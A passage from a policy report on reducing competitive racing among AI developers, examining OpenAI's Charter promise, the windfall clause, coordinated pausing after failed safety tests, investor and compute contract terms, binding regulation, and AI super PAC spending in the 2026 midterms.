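The promise moves the leading project closer to Low Exposure, since OpenAI would not overtake it while it ran extra safety tests. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI to qualify. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), written by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A company that confident can easily conclude that no rival will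 get there first. High Trust is also scarce. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) describes a deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic, which would otherwise be an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help.

OpenAI's investors would bear most of the cost of stopping. After the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. New shares have since reduced the Foundation's stake to roughly 22 percent. If stopping halved OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, the Foundation would lose nearly $140 billion and the other shareholders about $490 billion. All of them would lose less if OpenAI could keep selling its existing products, or if the other project paid for OpenAI's help in shares, but the Charter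 does not address either possibility. An agreement with a competitor to stop competing would also risk an antitrust suit.

The promise was easier to keep when OpenAI capped its investors' profits, because they had already given up the largest gains. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise and the cap together as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The promise remained in place after the restructuring removed the cap.

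Its legal standing is now weaker, though. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the old operating agreement, which put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit." Under the new structure, Delaware's attorney general required the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, and neither side can end that agreement alone. But the memorandum does not list the Charter among the documents that the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could publish a revised Charter without the promise.

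The memorandum also says that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Directors would therefore have to ignore investors' losses from helping a rival if that counts as a safety issue, but could weigh them against the mission if it is an ordinary business decision. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates safety issues from business decisions.

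The nonprofit has some power to impose costs on investors. Its safety committee can halt a model's release, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice. Delaying a model costs investors far less than leaving the race would.

OpenAI has also described its principles differently since the restructuring. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five principles without repeating the promise, though he expected periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" on safety problems. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that these five principles guide its work. The Charter, including the promise, was still on its website in September. An attorney general might try to enforce the promise, but its trigger is so vague that a violation would be hard to prove.

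### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The share rises with a company's profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

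| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Donation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10 percent of its profit. A runner-up that earned $1 trillion would give away $7.3 billion. The clause therefore reduces the winner's lead in profits by 12 percent, from $4 trillion to about $3.5 trillion.

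This is a small step toward Low Advantage. In the two-company example, a levy would have to take 75 percent of the $2,000 billion market to remove the incentive to race. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to reduce inequality, rather than to slow a race, and they deliberately set the rates so that a company always gains by earning more.

Signing the clause has the lowest expected cost while a windfall looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a hypothetical company that, in 2019, had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting future payments at 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at about $650 million, though those assumptions give roughly $1 billion. If the same payments had a 10 percent chance of starting in 2036, the expected cost in 2026 would be roughly $200 billion. Investors who value a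 company at more than $1 trillion already expect very large profits, so they have much more reason to resist the clause than investors did in 2019.

Shareholders would probably struggle to overturn a clause that a company signed early, because American courts give managers wide latitude over donations and judge a decision by what was known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay then but later brought him more than $5 billion. That defense would be weaker for a clause signed today at an expected cost of $200 billion, although directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to accept such a cost.

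A later board could repeal a clause that existed only as company policy. A contract with an outside charity would be harder to escape, but the board might still negotiate a settlement or move profits into a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use loopholes or creative accounting.

OpenAI's profit cap is the closest real test. The company adopted it in 2019, when enormous profits were a remote possibility. It dropped the cap in 2025, before it had made any profit, after investors had made billions of dollars of funding conditional on a restructuring. The nonprofit received a stake in return, which was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

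### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside organizations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
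3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. The developer investigates the dangerous capability and adds precautions.
5. Developers resume work only after meeting set safety thresholds.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models they already sell, so the pause could cut revenue immediately. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and how similar two models must be. A company could have to withdraw a product because of a rival's failed test if similarity is defined broadly, but could carry on and catch up if it is defined narrowly.

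The scheme improves Low Exposure because a developer that reports a dangerous result does not fall behind if everyone else stops too. Without that assurance, a developer has a reason not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI took most of these steps alone in August 2026, when it paused some training because of Astra's hacking ability. Its rivals knew about the pause but did not join it.

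Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What holds developers to it | How investors could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Press a company to resume early |
| Contract among developers | Liability for breaking the contract | Accept the damages as a cost of racing |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's agreement with the same auditor | Press a company not to renew the agreement |
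| Law | Fines and other penalties | Lobby to weaken or repeal the law |

A voluntary pause can last a week or two. After its August pause, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, while it was trying to raise money. A pause of many months would give investors time to move to a developer that had not stopped, and nothing would prevent the paused company from resuming early.

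A contract adds protection only if breaking it costs a company more than the company would earn by racing. In the two-company example, the damages would have to exceed $150 billion per period. A court might also refuse to enforce the contract if it found that the pause violated antitrust law.

A shared auditor would help with High Trust, because developers would hear about a failed test from someone other than a competitor. But the auditor could not stop a company from leaving when its agreement expired.

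The legal version of the pause is the most likely to survive investor pressure. Investors could not avoid the pause by moving their money from one covered developer to another, so managers would have less reason to fear losing investment.

### Financial terms that would make slowing cheaper

A developer can negotiate easier terms with its own investors and suppliers without making any agreement with competitors, which lowers the antitrust risk.

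Some investors already provide funding without capability milestones. SoftBank's $30 billion investment in OpenAI in 2026 had fixed payment dates, and the buyers in Anthropic's listing paid for their shares without requiring technical progress. If a contract has a milestone, the investor could extend the deadline by the length of a safety pause. For example, Google could exclude the paused months when it checks whether Anthropic has earned enough revenue to receive more financing.

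Most compute contracts are confidential, so it is unclear whether any of them allow a developer to delay payments during a pause. Under its known contracts, Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. If it canceled its SpaceX contracts for a pause, it might not get that capacity back.

Suppose a developer owes $30 billion for six months of capacity, and its supplier could rent 70 percent of that capacity to other customers at the same price. If the developer paused, the supplier would lose only $9 billion, so it could accept that amount instead of $30 billion. But if the new customers were rival developers, the arrangement would help them race. The contract could forbid the supplier from renting the capacity for frontier training, though the supplier would then find fewer customers and charge more for the right to pause.

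Developers can also prepare for a pause on their own. Alaga and Schuett repeat earlier advice to plan other uses for idle compute and avoid promising release dates. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because of AI safety concerns. A private company has no daily share price that could fall if it paused. However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because it had just told investors to expect much less revenue than it had forecast a month earlier.

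### Rules for every developer

A binding rule removes much of the need for companies to trust each other. In the two-company example, a penalty of more than $150 billion for racing would make pacing the better choice for each company, whatever it expected its rival to do.

Askell and colleagues think regulation and liability help explain why drug companies do not cut safety to the minimum, even though they also profit from reaching the market early. Their paper also compares voluntary safety programs in the nuclear and chemical industries. Experts generally consider the nuclear program more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. The White House accord lacks such penalties, so it is closer to the chemical program in this respect.

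Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring those dangers sooner. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. This would reduce the reward for finishing a dangerous model first, but a developer could still race to train one for its own use. Amodei's November proposal added speed limits to address that gap. An American law would still do little to constrain Chinese developers, so the United States would need some other assurance about them.

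### Political spending on AI rules

AI investors and companies are already spending heavily to influence such rules. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American political committees that can accept unlimited donations to campaign independently for or against candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) uses federal election filings to trace the two largest networks before the November 2026 midterm elections.

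| Group | Position | Main AI donors | Money it passed on or spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Opposes rules that it believes constrain innovation | $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | About $52 million, including $20 million each to a super PAC aimed at Democrats and one aimed at Republicans |
| Public First Action | Supports AI safety rules | $40 million from Anthropic | $24.3 million to three super PACs |

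The $40 million figure comes from Anthropic's own announcements, because Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. A restricted gift can still free other money for campaigning. Amodei personally gave another $1 million to the Public First super PAC network.

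These totals leave out ordinary lobbying and other companies' political committees. They are also far smaller than what shareholders have at stake. A law that reduced OpenAI's valuation by 1 percent would cost its owners $12.5 billion, 100 times what Leading the Future raised. Anthropic's $40 million is about what the company spent every 18 hours on compute for future models in the first half of 2026.

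Donations are better evidence of what people want than public statements, because they cost money. Anthropic's gift supports its claim to want binding rules, although such rules might also burden its smaller competitors. Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and from investors, not from OpenAI itself. The group generally opposes restrictive rules, but that does not show how each donor would view a law on pacing.

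Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who lost in June. Bores had written an AI safety bill in New York and later joined the state legislators who called on developers to negotiate a pacing framework.

The networks were more cautious in the general election, putting only 5 percent of their direct spending into closely contested races. Campaign finance experts attributed this to public hostility toward AI. Koltai found that the networks' ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Bores said the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."
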